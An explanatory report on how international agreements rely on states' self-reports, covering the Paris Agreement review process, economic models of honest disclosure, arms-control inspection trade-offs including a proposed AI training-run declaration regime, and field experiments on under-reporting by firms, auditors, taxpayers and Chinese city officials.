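# Self-reporting in international agreements when states have strong reasons to conceal

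## How treaties that rely on national reports work

Many international agreements depend on states to report their own conduct. A government that has promised to cut emissions, limit its fishing or give up a class of weapons periodically reports what it has done, and experts or other governments review the report. Governments accept this arrangement, known as report-and-review, partly because it costs little and leaves their sovereignty largely intact, but it relies on the party with the most to hide to write the report.

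Treaties differ in how much monitoring they require beyond states' own reports. Koremenos and Raustiala (2010), in *Information & International Agreements*, compared nearly 200 treaties from a random sample of the United Nations Treaty Series. Some have no monitoring provisions, some have very basic ones, and a few have elaborate systems. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly sends inspectors to nuclear facilities. Other treaties rely on self-reports alone, under what the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott calls "assurance provisions." These let a state show its partners that it means to comply, but the partners may doubt the accuracy of its reports.

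That doubt matters most where a state gains by concealment, which means knowingly omitting or falsifying something it should report. Weapons programmes are the familiar example. Advanced AI may become another, since a government could secretly do the work that an AI agreement would most need to cover.

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is a useful example of report-and-review because its member states, called Parties, publicly set out each step. The rules are in the *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), a document of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The UNFCCC is the Agreement's parent treaty, and its secretariat runs the system.

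### Compiling the report

The state begins with an inventory, a periodic national account of the quantities an agreement covers. Under the Paris Agreement, the inventory covers seven greenhouse gases for each year from 1990, across energy, industry, agriculture, land use and waste. Developing countries that lack the capacity may report three gases and fewer years. The state also describes its progress towards the target it set for itself, its "nationally determined contribution". Every two years, it submits a biennial transparency report, with the inventory and the progress account at its core.

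Officials measure few of these emissions directly. For most activities they multiply two numbers:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data record how much of something happened, such as tonnes of coal burned or head of cattle kept. The emission factor is the amount of gas that each unit releases. If a state's power stations burn 10 million tonnes of coal in a year and each tonne releases 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the entry for coal power is 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Officials repeat this calculation for every category, convert the other gases into their carbon dioxide equivalent, and add the results to get a national total.

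A state can take the emission factor from the default values of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, or from national research. If it uses national research, it has to explain its choice. The activity data come from the state's own statisticians, ministries and companies.

Where officials have no number to enter, they enter a code. "NO" means that the activity does not occur in the country, "NE" that nobody has estimated it, "IE" that the figure is included elsewhere in the inventory, and "C" that reporting it would disclose confidential information. UNFCCC rules also let states merge some categories to protect business and military information, and they limit what a state may leave out as insignificant. A state that emits 200 million tonnes a year may leave out a source that, by its own estimate, probably emits less than 100,000 tonnes, but everything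 it leaves out on this ground must total less than 200,000 tonnes.

### Review by experts

After a state submits its report, the secretariat assembles a review team from a roster of experts, most of them nominated by governments. The experts serve in a personal capacity. The team has two lead reviewers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and no team reviews the same state twice in a row. The team should send its first questions at least four weeks before a set review week, and the state should try to supply any further information within two weeks of a request. At the end of the review week, the team hands over its draft findings, which give a "recommendation" where the state has missed a mandatory requirement and an "encouragement" where it has missed an optional one. The state then has a month to comment on the draft report, though a developing country can take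 three months if it needs them. The secretariat publishes the final version, which should be ready within twelve months of the start of the review.

Under the UNFCCC rules, all this happens in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner, respectful of national sovereignty". Reviewers therefore visit a country only with its consent, and a developing country with limited capacity may choose a remote review. A state can mark information it shows the team as confidential, and the team must then leave it out of the public report. Reviewers may not judge whether a state's target or policies are adequate, or whether a developing country needs the exemptions it has claimed.

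The lead reviewers set a similar limit for conditional targets, which a state undertakes to meet only if, for example, it receives enough foreign finance. According to the UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026), the state assesses how far the conditions were met, and the review team should not make its own assessment.

Within these limits, the checking is detailed. Reviewers and secretariat staff look for missing tables, gap codes that have changed since the last submission, and figures that are out of line with those for adjacent years. They check whether the state used an accepted method. They also divide reported emissions by reported activity to get an "implied emission factor", which they compare with a range of values. If the invented state reported only 12 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from its 10 million tonnes of coal,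 the implied factor would be 1.2, half the true value, and the team would have reason to query it.

If officials enter 9 million tonnes of coal instead of 10, they report 21.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the implied factor is still exactly 2.4. If they have also reduced every earlier year's figure by a tenth, the trend stays smooth.

Another check might catch the officials. States should compare their total for fuel combustion with the "reference approach", a separate estimate based on the fuel supplied to the whole economy (production plus imports, minus exports and additions to stocks). If the officials altered the power-station figure but forgot the supply figure, the two estimates would differ by 2.4 million tonnes. If they altered both, the estimates would agree, but a reviewer could still check public trade statistics, because the countries that sold the coal keep their own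 records. That check would not work for coal mined domestically, which leaves no foreign record.

Reviewers can check a report's format, methods, internal consistency and agreement with published figures, but they cannot establish whether the underlying data are true. Verification specialists distinguish correctness, meaning that what a state declared is accurate, from completeness, meaning that it left nothing out. Reviewers under the Paris Agreement also check "completeness", but by this they mean that the state has addressed every category in the guidelines. This check would not reveal a power station missing from the national statistics, because the omission leaves no blank cell in the table.

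### Questions from other states

After the experts finish, other governments question the state in a stage called "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress". Any Party may submit written questions through an online platform, which opens three months before a session at the UN climate talks. The state should answer in writing a month before the session, though it may reply that a question falls outside the scope of the exercise. At the session, it gives a presentation and takes further questions. The secretariat records the session and publishes the recording.

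*At COP31, a Little-Known Process Could Help Hold Countries Accountable* (Cogswell, 2026) describes the questions as non-confrontational but argues that they still let countries probe each other's efforts. In June 2026, the United Kingdom had to explain how it would make the remaining cuts needed to meet its targets. Such questions concern policy and progress, and start from the reported emissions. *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, an October 2026 evaluation by the Center for Global Sustainability, found the expert reviews constructive but reported that the public stage had drawn far less attention from governments and civil society than its designers envisioned. The cycle carries no penalty, although "significant and persistent inconsistencies" can bring a state before the Agreement's compliance committee.

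### How many states report

The first biennial transparency reports were due on 31 December 2024. UNFCCC's *BTR Review Newsletter Issue 2* (2025) counted 88 Parties that met the deadline and 22 more that reported by the end of September 2025. *Transparency Outlook* (Jigme, 2026), a February 2026 presentation by a manager at the secretariat, counted 129 reports and 50 reviews conducted during 2025. Review then sped up, and by 17 November 2026 there were 140 first reports and 112 completed reviews. By then 80 Parties had taken part in the question stage, up from 12 at the end of 2025. These figures, the most recent available, come from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the COP31 climate summit in Antalya. Governments did not adopt the decision, as the UN climate chief confirmed in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*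 (Stiell, 2026).

The second reports are due on 31 December 2026. As of 20 May, UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026) listed inventories from 38 Parties, most of them industrialised countries, but no complete reports. The least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion in both rounds.

This is a respectable turnout for a system without penalties. However, the counts measure only willingness to report, so they would include a state that falsified its coal figures.

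### Three sources of information

A national report is only one way to learn what a state has done. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell, in a 1998 article that Koremenos and Raustiala summarise, distinguished three sources of information in international agreements:

- Self-reporting is a party's account of its own conduct.
- "Other reporting" is an account of that conduct from somebody else, such as an inspector, a rival government or a private organisation.
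- "Problem reporting" concerns the condition that the agreement is meant to improve, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air or the number of whales in the sea.

Problem reporting is attractive because no single party controls it, but it is a poor way to assign blame. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere reflects everyone's combined emissions, so a rise does not identify the state that caused it. Scientists need further measurements and calculations to trace emissions to individual countries, and the results have sometimes differed from those countries' inventories.

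Reporting by others can identify a state that violates a treaty, and Koremenos and Raustiala describe several ways to organise it. They borrow two terms from the study of the US Congress. In a "police patrol", a central body regularly searches for violations, as nuclear inspectors do. In a "fire alarm", private parties complain when they come across a violation, as foreign investors do under investment treaties. States can also monitor one another remotely through national technical means, such as satellites that follow whaling boats or seismic stations that detect underground nuclear tests. All of these are forms of independent detection, which means learning about a party's conduct without relying on that party for the information.

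Some activities are easier to detect independently than others. Mitchell contrasted ballistic missile tests, which are obvious, with dumping at sea, which is easily concealed, and noted that a ban is easier to monitor than a more complex set of limits. Xinyuan Dai, another political scientist in Koremenos and Raustiala's survey, added that the victims of a violation can monitor compliance with little effort if they notice the harm and can easily tell where it came from. Unreported coal emissions fail the second condition because people everywhere share the warming, and nobody can trace a portion of it to one state's understated figures. The Paris procedure makes little formal use of reports from sources other than the state under review. The experts start from the state's submission, and other governments start from that submission and the experts' report on it.

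### Ways a report can fail

A national report can let its readers down in six ways.

- The state never sends it. More than fifty Parties to the Paris Agreement had sent no first report by mid-November 2026, though some of them were free not to.
- The state sends it late. Of the 140 first reports, 52 came after the deadline. The pattern is not peculiar to climate: EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global Biodiversity Framework* (2026) reported that 125 of the 196 Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity sent their latest national reports in time for a global review that depended on them.
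- The state sends an incomplete report, with years or sectors missing or with "NE" and "C" in place of numbers.
- The state adopts a convenient definition, so that each figure is accurate on its own terms and the total still misleads. Under the Paris rules a state may, for example, treat emissions from natural disturbances on managed land separately, as long as it explains its approach and indicates whether its totals include them.
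- Officials make a mistake, such as a wrong emission factor or a source counted twice.
- Officials falsify the report. They know the true figure and enter another.

Gaps in national reports often have innocent causes. UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) draws on developing countries' reports and on submissions from governments. In it, more than twenty Parties said they depended on a handful of trained experts, and many relied heavily on foreign consultants to compile their inventories. They also complained of missing data and long delays in funding. These are the governments' own explanations, and there is little reason to doubt most of them, but a state with something to hide can plausibly give the same ones, so reviewers often cannot tell error from concealment. A ministry may enter "NE" (not estimated) because it has no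 statistician or because it has orders to leave the figure out, and in both cases reviewers can do little more than recommend that it supply an estimate next time.

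## When a state gains by reporting honestly

If reviewers cannot tell an honest gap in a report from a deliberate one, accurate reporting depends largely on whether the government has its own reasons to tell the truth. Economists have worked out when such reasons exist, mostly for firms and individuals. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, working paper 1991, journal article 1994) examines why offenders would report themselves and what the authorities gain by inviting them to.

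### What a confession can cost

In the model, an authority examines people at random, and an examination always uncovers a violation. It examines each person with probability p, and a violator it catches pays a penalty, s. A violator who confesses pays a different amount, r, and escapes examination. Silence costs p × s on average, so a violator confesses only if

r ≤ p × s

Suppose that s is 100 and p is 0.2. A violator that stays silent then faces an average penalty of 20, so r can be at most 20. The violator would accept a penalty of 15 for confessing and refuse one of 30. This assumes that violators care only about the average. Kaplow and Shavell note that people who dislike risk would accept a penalty somewhat above 20 to avoid the uncertainty.

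The authority gains because it has fewer firms to examine. Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms have broken a rule. Without confessions, the authority examines a fifth of the firms, or 200. If it sets r at 20, the 300 violators confess and it examines a fifth of the remaining 700, or 140. The number of violations stays the same because a violator's expected penalty is 20 either way.

However, the 300 firms confess because of those 140 examinations. If the authority cut p to 0.05, it could charge at most 5 for a confession, and if it stopped examining anyone, it could charge nothing. Self-reporting reduces the number of inspections needed, but some are still necessary. Researchers have also tested the link between audits and honesty in field experiments.

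Violators may also confess to something minor to hide something serious. Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to make the chance of examination highest for people who report no violation, lower for those who admit a minor one, and zero for those who admit the worst one. Suppose the penalty is 20 for admitting the worst violation and 10 for admitting a minor one, while the maximum penalty is still 100. The authority should then examine 20% of those who report nothing and about 11% of those who admit the minor violation. Someone who admitted the minor violation to hide the worst one would pay 10 and face a one-in-nine chance of paying another 90, for an expected total of 20, the same as the penalty for telling the truth. Reviewers under the Paris Agreement have no comparable rule, and they find less to question in a tidy report than in a messy one.

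The savings depend on how the authority looks for violations. Police watching a road for speeding still have to watch the other drivers after one has confessed. Similarly, a satellite that photographs a stretch of ocean costs the same no matter how many of the states fishing there have admitted to overfishing.

### When the truth itself is costly

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a firm that confesses loses only the penalty. When a fact becomes known, a state may lose far more, such as a military secret or access to a foreign market. This loss is the exposure cost, d, and the state bears it even if the agreement imposes no penalty. The original model does not include d, so this report adds it in the extension that follows.

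A state that reports loses r + d. If it stays silent, others may still detect what it is hiding, in which case it loses both the penalty and the secret, so silence costs p × (s + d) on average. Under a non-punitive procedure, which answers an admitted shortfall with help or advice, r is zero. Honesty then pays only if

p ≥ d / (s + d)

| Penalty for concealment (s) | Exposure cost (d) | Lowest p at which honesty pays |
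|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | one third |
| 100 | 900 | 0.9 |
| 0 | any amount above 0 | 1 (certain detection) |

A detection probability of 0.2 was enough to make violators confess and accept a penalty of 20. If exposure itself also sets the state back 50, that probability is too low to make it confess even without a penalty, because it loses 50 by reporting and an expected 30 by staying silent. To get it to report, the other parties would have to offer something worth 20, such as aid or technology. They could instead raise the penalty for concealment, but it would have to be very large when the state has a lot to lose from exposure. If the loss from exposure (d) is 900 and the detection probability (p) stays at 0.2, the penalty (s) has to reach 3,600.

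The last row of the table matters most for treaties that avoid punishment. If the other parties do nothing to a state they catch hiding a shortfall, the state expects to lose p × d by staying silent and d by reporting, so it will report only if detection is certain. A treaty can be lenient towards admitted shortfalls and still get honest reports, but not if it is also lenient towards concealment. This holds whichever side is right in the long dispute over whether treaties should punish shortfalls or help states to correct them. Leniency towards admitted shortfalls gives the other parties better information but weakens deterrence, because a state that breaks the rules and admits it loses nothing except the secret.

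A report and independent detection often expose different amounts, although the formula assumes they expose the same amount. A satellite image may show that a building exists without showing what happens inside it. If detection exposes only half of a secret worth 50, the necessary p rises from one third to 0.4. A state might also report to a body that keeps most of the details confidential. If the report exposes only 10 of the secret's value while detection would still expose all 50, a p of about 0.07 is enough. An agreement can therefore encourage honesty by making reports less revealing as well as by making detection more likely.

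### Who sets the penalty

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, an authority chooses p, s and r, but no authority does this for states. Other governments decide how to penalize concealment, and they may do nothing, especially if the state is powerful or they need its cooperation on other issues.

Reputation and repeated dealings can partly fill the gap. A state caught lying under one agreement may find it harder to negotiate the next, and its partners may stop complying themselves. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, cites research on arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union that had no formal enforcement provisions. Each side expected the other to retaliate against a dramatic violation, which helped keep both compliant. Such penalties are hard to predict, though, and do little to deter a government that expects to gain a decisive advantage before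 anyone can respond. Reputation also affects r, because an admission can embarrass a government even when the procedure is non-punitive on paper.

Parts of a government can also differ in what they know and what they stand to lose from disclosure. Kaplow and Shavell observe that some people fail to report because they do not know what they have done, and the same can be true of ministries. A climate ministry may not know how much fuel the armed forces burn. In other cases, the people who decide what to disclose are the ones who would suffer from exposure, even if the country would lose little. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe how Soviet political leaders in the 1980s reconsidered their military's resistance to inspections. The leaders concluded that the generals were mostly protecting themselves from the discovery of waste and incompetence. Exposure would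 do the Soviet Union much less harm than the generals had suggested, and the leaders accepted inspections.

### Silence as bad news

Honest states might also expose dishonest ones without any penalty. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality will usually do so, because buyers take silence as a sign of poor quality. Economists call this "unraveling".

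Imagine five states with 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 banned missiles. Each can prove its number, and each wants its neighbours to think the number is low. If nobody discloses anything, the neighbours assume the average, 20, for every state. The states with 0 and 10 do better by proving their numbers. The average among the silent states is then 30, so the state with 20 discloses too. That raises the average to 35, so the state with 30 does the same. Only the state with 40 is still silent, so its neighbours can infer how many missiles it has.

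A state gains by reporting honestly only if it can prove what it discloses. A national report is just a claim, and a government with 40 missiles can report zero as easily as a government with none.

Disclosure must also have only small drawbacks for the state. Suppose disclosing is as bad for each state as having its neighbours overestimate its arsenal by 8 missiles. The states with 30 and 40 missiles would then both stay silent, and nobody could tell them apart. If disclosing were as bad as an overestimate of 25, even the state with no missiles would stay silent, since disclosure would lower its neighbours' estimate by only 20.

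The audience has to know that the state has the information. According to the economics paper *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, unraveling stops when the audience is unsure what the other party knows. A government that enters "NE" (not estimated) in its inventory benefits from this doubt, because the figure may not exist. It can also make sure the figure does not exist by never collecting the data.

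Finally, everyone has to agree on what counts as bad news. Commercial evidence suggests that the best performers, as well as the worst, may stay silent. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), a Columbia Law School site, reports research in which the best business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. States also have several audiences at once. Coe and Vaynman recount that British officials in the early 1930s opposed arms inspections partly because inspectors would have seen how few weapons and supplies Britain had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Small stocks might have reassured a state that feared British power, but they would have alarmed France, which relied on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

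Iraq is the clearest case of an audience misreading silence. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam might fear for his safety. Coe and Vaynman conclude that this fear drove the obstruction, and that without the fear Iraq would have accepted inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about the war is speculative, but Iraq clearly had a strong reason to obstruct inspectors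 even when it had no banned weapons.

Higher penalties do not always make people more forthcoming, either. Dye's (2017) *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* models a seller who owes buyers damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, the seller discloses less often when the damages or the chance of being caught rise, possibly because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset the seller says nothing about. Treaty partners seldom receive compensation for a concealed violation, so the result may not carry over to them. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a larger s always produces more honesty, because the audience may change its behaviour too.

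### Who notices a violation

The probability of detection is therefore crucial, and it varies greatly between agreements. Dai asks whether victims can notice a violation and trace it, and whether their own governments want to protect them. The combinations of these two conditions give four ways of monitoring a treaty.

| | Victims can easily detect violations | Victims cannot easily detect violations |
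|---|---|---|
| **Governments protect the victims** | Victims detect violations and their governments complain (trade) | The treaty organisation investigates (nuclear weapons, International Monetary Fund lending) |
| **Governments do not reliably protect the victims** | Victims detect violations and private groups publicise them (human rights) | Private groups detect and publicise violations (many environmental treaties) |

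In trade, an exporter notices when a foreign government blocks its goods, and the exporter's government can take the case to the World Trade Organization. The WTO also reviews members' trade policies, based partly on their own reports, but Dai found that these reviews do little to uncover violations.

Self-reporting works especially badly for human rights. Victims of abuses know what happened to them and who did it, but the violator is usually their own government. In a 1992 UN survey of 164 states that had joined major human rights treaties, nearly all were late with at least one report. Outsiders can improve reporting. The UN Human Rights Committee found Japan's first report, in 1980, too vague. Before Japan submitted its second, in 1987, twelve Japanese organisations obtained copies and published reports of their own.

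The International Labour Organization has such a check, since workers and employers sit with governments on the committee that handles the reports. The organization has received more than 80% of the reports due in almost every year since it was founded. This figure measures punctuality rather than truth, but Dai argues that the arrangement also discourages false statements, because governments know in advance that people with first-hand knowledge will check their reports.

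Environmental groups have made some important discoveries, as when Greenpeace caught Russia dumping low-level nuclear waste in the Sea of Japan. But these groups choose their own targets, and often care more about political effect than about a complete record. For a state that no campaigner is interested in, p may be close to zero.

Secret weapons harm nobody until a state tests, uses or threatens to use them, so governments cannot rely on victims to notice violations without inspections. But the potential victims are other states, which have strong reason to want inspections. Dai uses this to explain why governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency the money and authority to inspect nuclear facilities. The same reasoning does not explain why they have agreed to so few inspections of other weapons.

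### Access that reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a military base has no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

In their model, one state may arm in secret while another offers it concessions for holding back. In each period, a secret effort succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then sees the new weapons. If it fails, monitoring may still detect the attempt, with probability τ. The chance that cheating comes to light in a given period is therefore

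λ + τ × (1 − λ)

If λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5, for example, the chance is 0.55. The state will keep its promise if this chance, multiplied by what it would lose if the deal ended, is at least its expected gain from cheating. This sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. When a rival can meet this requirement with satellites and spies, the two sides can make a deal without inspections.

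When a rival cannot detect violations well enough on its own, the state has to let inspectors in, but there is also a limit to how much access it can give. Beyond that limit, the inspecting side learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If inspectors need a 70% chance of detecting a violation, but any access that gives them more than 50% would expose too much, no agreement is possible. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the inspections as thorough as necessary. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

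In this model, exposing secrets to inspectors harms innocent states as well as guilty ones. The amount of harm depends partly on the weapon, since small items that resemble civilian goods require more intrusive searches, and partly on what else inspectors would find nearby. They would find fewer secrets at a civilian factory in a country with a free press than at a military plant in a closed one.

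Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because civilian aircraft factories could switch to military production and checking them would have required inspections that Britain opposed. During the Cold War, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty succeeded with a narrower arrangement. American negotiators had proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones.

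These cases come from very different periods, and the archives show officials explicitly weighing the value of inspections against the secrets they would reveal. This is good evidence that the trade-off obstructed agreements, though it cannot prove that the failed negotiations would otherwise have succeeded. Coe and Vaynman accept that, in principle, a neutral inspector who announces only whether a state has complied could solve the problem. But both sides would have to trust the inspector to report violations and to keep out spies, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that spies would be kept out.

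*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies the trade-off to AI. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a certain size. A training run is the process that produces an AI model, and the largest use thousands of specialised chips. To check that a run stayed below the limit, monitors might examine a country's stock of chips, how they are connected and what they are doing. From the same information, monitors could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national security work. Better analysis would help them detect violations but also let them extract more secrets from the same records, including those stored for years. Daley expects states to respond by restricting access, which would increase uncertainty and lead their rivals to demand more access.

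He also doubts that a clear leader would take part at all if it believed its lead could become permanent. A state that was behind would welcome the warning that declarations provide, but they would weaken the leader's advantage. For the leader, the harm from exposure could then approach the value of the lead itself. If other states could threaten only a much smaller penalty, the leader would declare its work only if it was almost certain that they would discover it anyway.

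## Controlled tests of self-reporting

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, honesty depends on how likely a report is to be checked. This is hard to test on treaties because researchers rarely learn what a state should have reported. Factories, taxpayers and city officials are easier to study because someone with legal authority can repeat the measurement and compare it with the report.

Ordinary inspection records can mislead because inspectors tend to visit firms they already suspect. The firms with the most visits may have the most violations, whether or not the visits help. In a randomised trial, firms are chosen for visits by lottery, so the visited and unvisited firms should be alike at the start, and researchers can attribute later differences to the visits.

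### What firms leave off their own forms

The Norwegian environment agency ran a trial of this kind on firms that imported electronics, toys, construction products and other goods from Asia. There were about 2,000 such firms, and until 2007 the agency had hardly checked whether they followed the rules on hazardous substances. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) analysed 534 checks from 2008 to 2010. In 114 of them, an official visited the firm and filled in a form about its products, its waste and its knowledge of the rules. In the other 420, the firm filled in the same form itself and posted it to the agency.

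Officials found at least one violation in 54% of visits but in only 30% of the forms that firms completed themselves. Because firms were assigned by lottery, the two groups should have broken the rules about equally often. The forms therefore missed about 44% of the offenders that visits would have caught.

Telle accepts that some of those firms may have been ignorant of the regulations rather than dishonest, and that a visit may reveal different violations from a posted form. He called the gap "evasive reporting" in the working paper but chose the more neutral "under-reporting" in the journal version (Telle 2013). The agency did not record how serious each violation was, so the results do not show whether firms withheld the worst ones.

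### Who chooses and pays the checker

A regulator that cannot visit everyone may instead ask for reports from outside auditors, who are usually hired by the parties they audit. The High Court in the Indian state of Gujarat introduced such a scheme in 1996 for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired a certified auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator.

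An auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports. Despite these safeguards, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. The old rules continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

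- They drew lots to decide which auditor each plant had to use, so a plant could no longer shop around for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the auditors found. This covered the cost of the measurements and left a modest profit.
- They had staff from engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check, but the visits themselves came unannounced.
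- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy, judged by the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the researchers also ordered re-checks at a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, but in the re-checks, 59% did. Auditors had mostly reported figures slightly below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

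| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

As the second row shows, the new rules reduced this clustering but did not end it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

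In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. Auditors' honesty evidently depended a good deal on who paid them and who might check their work.

The trial shows less clearly which change had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but they were not randomly assigned. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still win business if auditors were not randomly assigned to plants. The trial therefore cannot isolate the effect of taking the choice of auditor away from the plant.

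Under the Paris Agreement, the secretariat picks the reviewers, which is similar to the first change. The review has no equivalent of the third change, in which a second team repeats a sample of the original measurements. The consultants who compile many developing countries' inventories also have the same reason to please their clients as Gujarat's auditors had.

### A second record of the same fact

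A regulator can check a self-reported figure without an auditor if someone else has already recorded it. Danish employers and banks report people's income directly to the tax authority. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half.

The auditors found almost no evasion on income that a third party had also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was low, at about 2.8% of tax liabilities according to Telle's summary, largely because third parties report most Danish income, which left taxpayers few chances to cheat.

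That comparison has a weakness, since people were not randomly assigned their type of income. The self-employed are the only source of information for more of their income than employees are, and they may differ from employees in other ways. The following year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected taxpayers. The letters raised the income that only the taxpayer reported and had no effect on income that a third party also reported. This supports the view that third-party reporting, and not just differences between people, explains the result of the earlier comparison.

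China's central government got better air pollution data by no longer relying on local officials to report it. City environment bureaus used to collect the data and submit it without outside validation, even though local leaders' promotions depended partly on meeting targets. From 2012, the government moved cities to a system that sent readings to the central authorities and the public in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings from just before and just after the switch at 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities.

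Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose immediately by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which is 35% of the average level recorded after the switch. The instruments that measured PM10 had not changed, and satellite measurements of haze showed no jump. The new system also required more hours of data per day, but the researchers found that this could not explain the rise. The rise lasted, according to the journal version (Greenstone and colleagues, 2022).

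This was not a randomised trial. Cities could switch before their deadline, so officials might have disguised the rise by picking a season when the air was clearing. But the rise was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched on the deadline.

The pattern across pollutants also suggests manipulation. PM10 determined a city's official pollution index more than 90% of the time, so officials had the most to gain by understating it. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6% after the switch, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change.

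Of the 74 cities with enough data for separate estimates, 33 had a statistically significant rise in PM10, so not every city appears to have cheated. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air understated their pollution more. Corruption convictions among local civil servants predicted understatement poorly.

Researchers had already suspected some of this from the published numbers. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) examined daily figures from 2001 to 2010 and found that about half of the cities reported dubious PM10 levels around the cut-off for an official "blue-sky day". The dubious figures tended to appear on days when they were hardest to detect. This kind of test works only near a cut-off, so it would miss an official who took a third off every reading, but the automatic monitors exposed that kind of under-reporting too.

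Reliable monitoring of one figure may also encourage people to falsify another. *E vs G Environmental Policy and Earnings Manipulation in China*, a 2025 conference paper, links the same monitoring reform to earnings manipulation by companies. If the link is causal, an agreement that verified one quantity well would also need checks for false reporting of related quantities.

### Whether the threat of a check is enough

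Checks are expensive, so regulators would like the prospect of one to be enough to keep people honest. The Norwegian agency tested this by writing to a random selection of importers, telling them that it would audit more firms and reminding them of the penalties. It later found violations at 41% of the firms that had received the letter and 33% of those that had not. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the letter helped.

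Actual checks seemed to change behaviour. Among firms that the agency had checked the year before, 26% were in violation, compared with 41% of firms it had not checked. A visit reduced later violations by 28 percentage points, and a self-completed form reduced them by 12. Even filling in a form may teach a firm what the rules require, which favours self-reporting. But most of the checks in the study were self-reports, so some of the improvement may come from firms that had learned what to write on the form.

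Telle suggests that the letter failed because the agency usually gave offenders a warning first and punished only those that ignored it. A firm could therefore wait to be caught and lose little. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the sanction s was close to zero for a first offence, so a higher probability of detection p barely mattered. The rise in p was also modest, since the agency made only about 50 visits a year, or one for every 40 firms.

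The Danish letters were far more alarming because they put the chance of an audit at 50% or 100%. Telle describes their effects as positive but surprisingly small, probably partly because employers and banks had already reported most people's income, which left little to correct.

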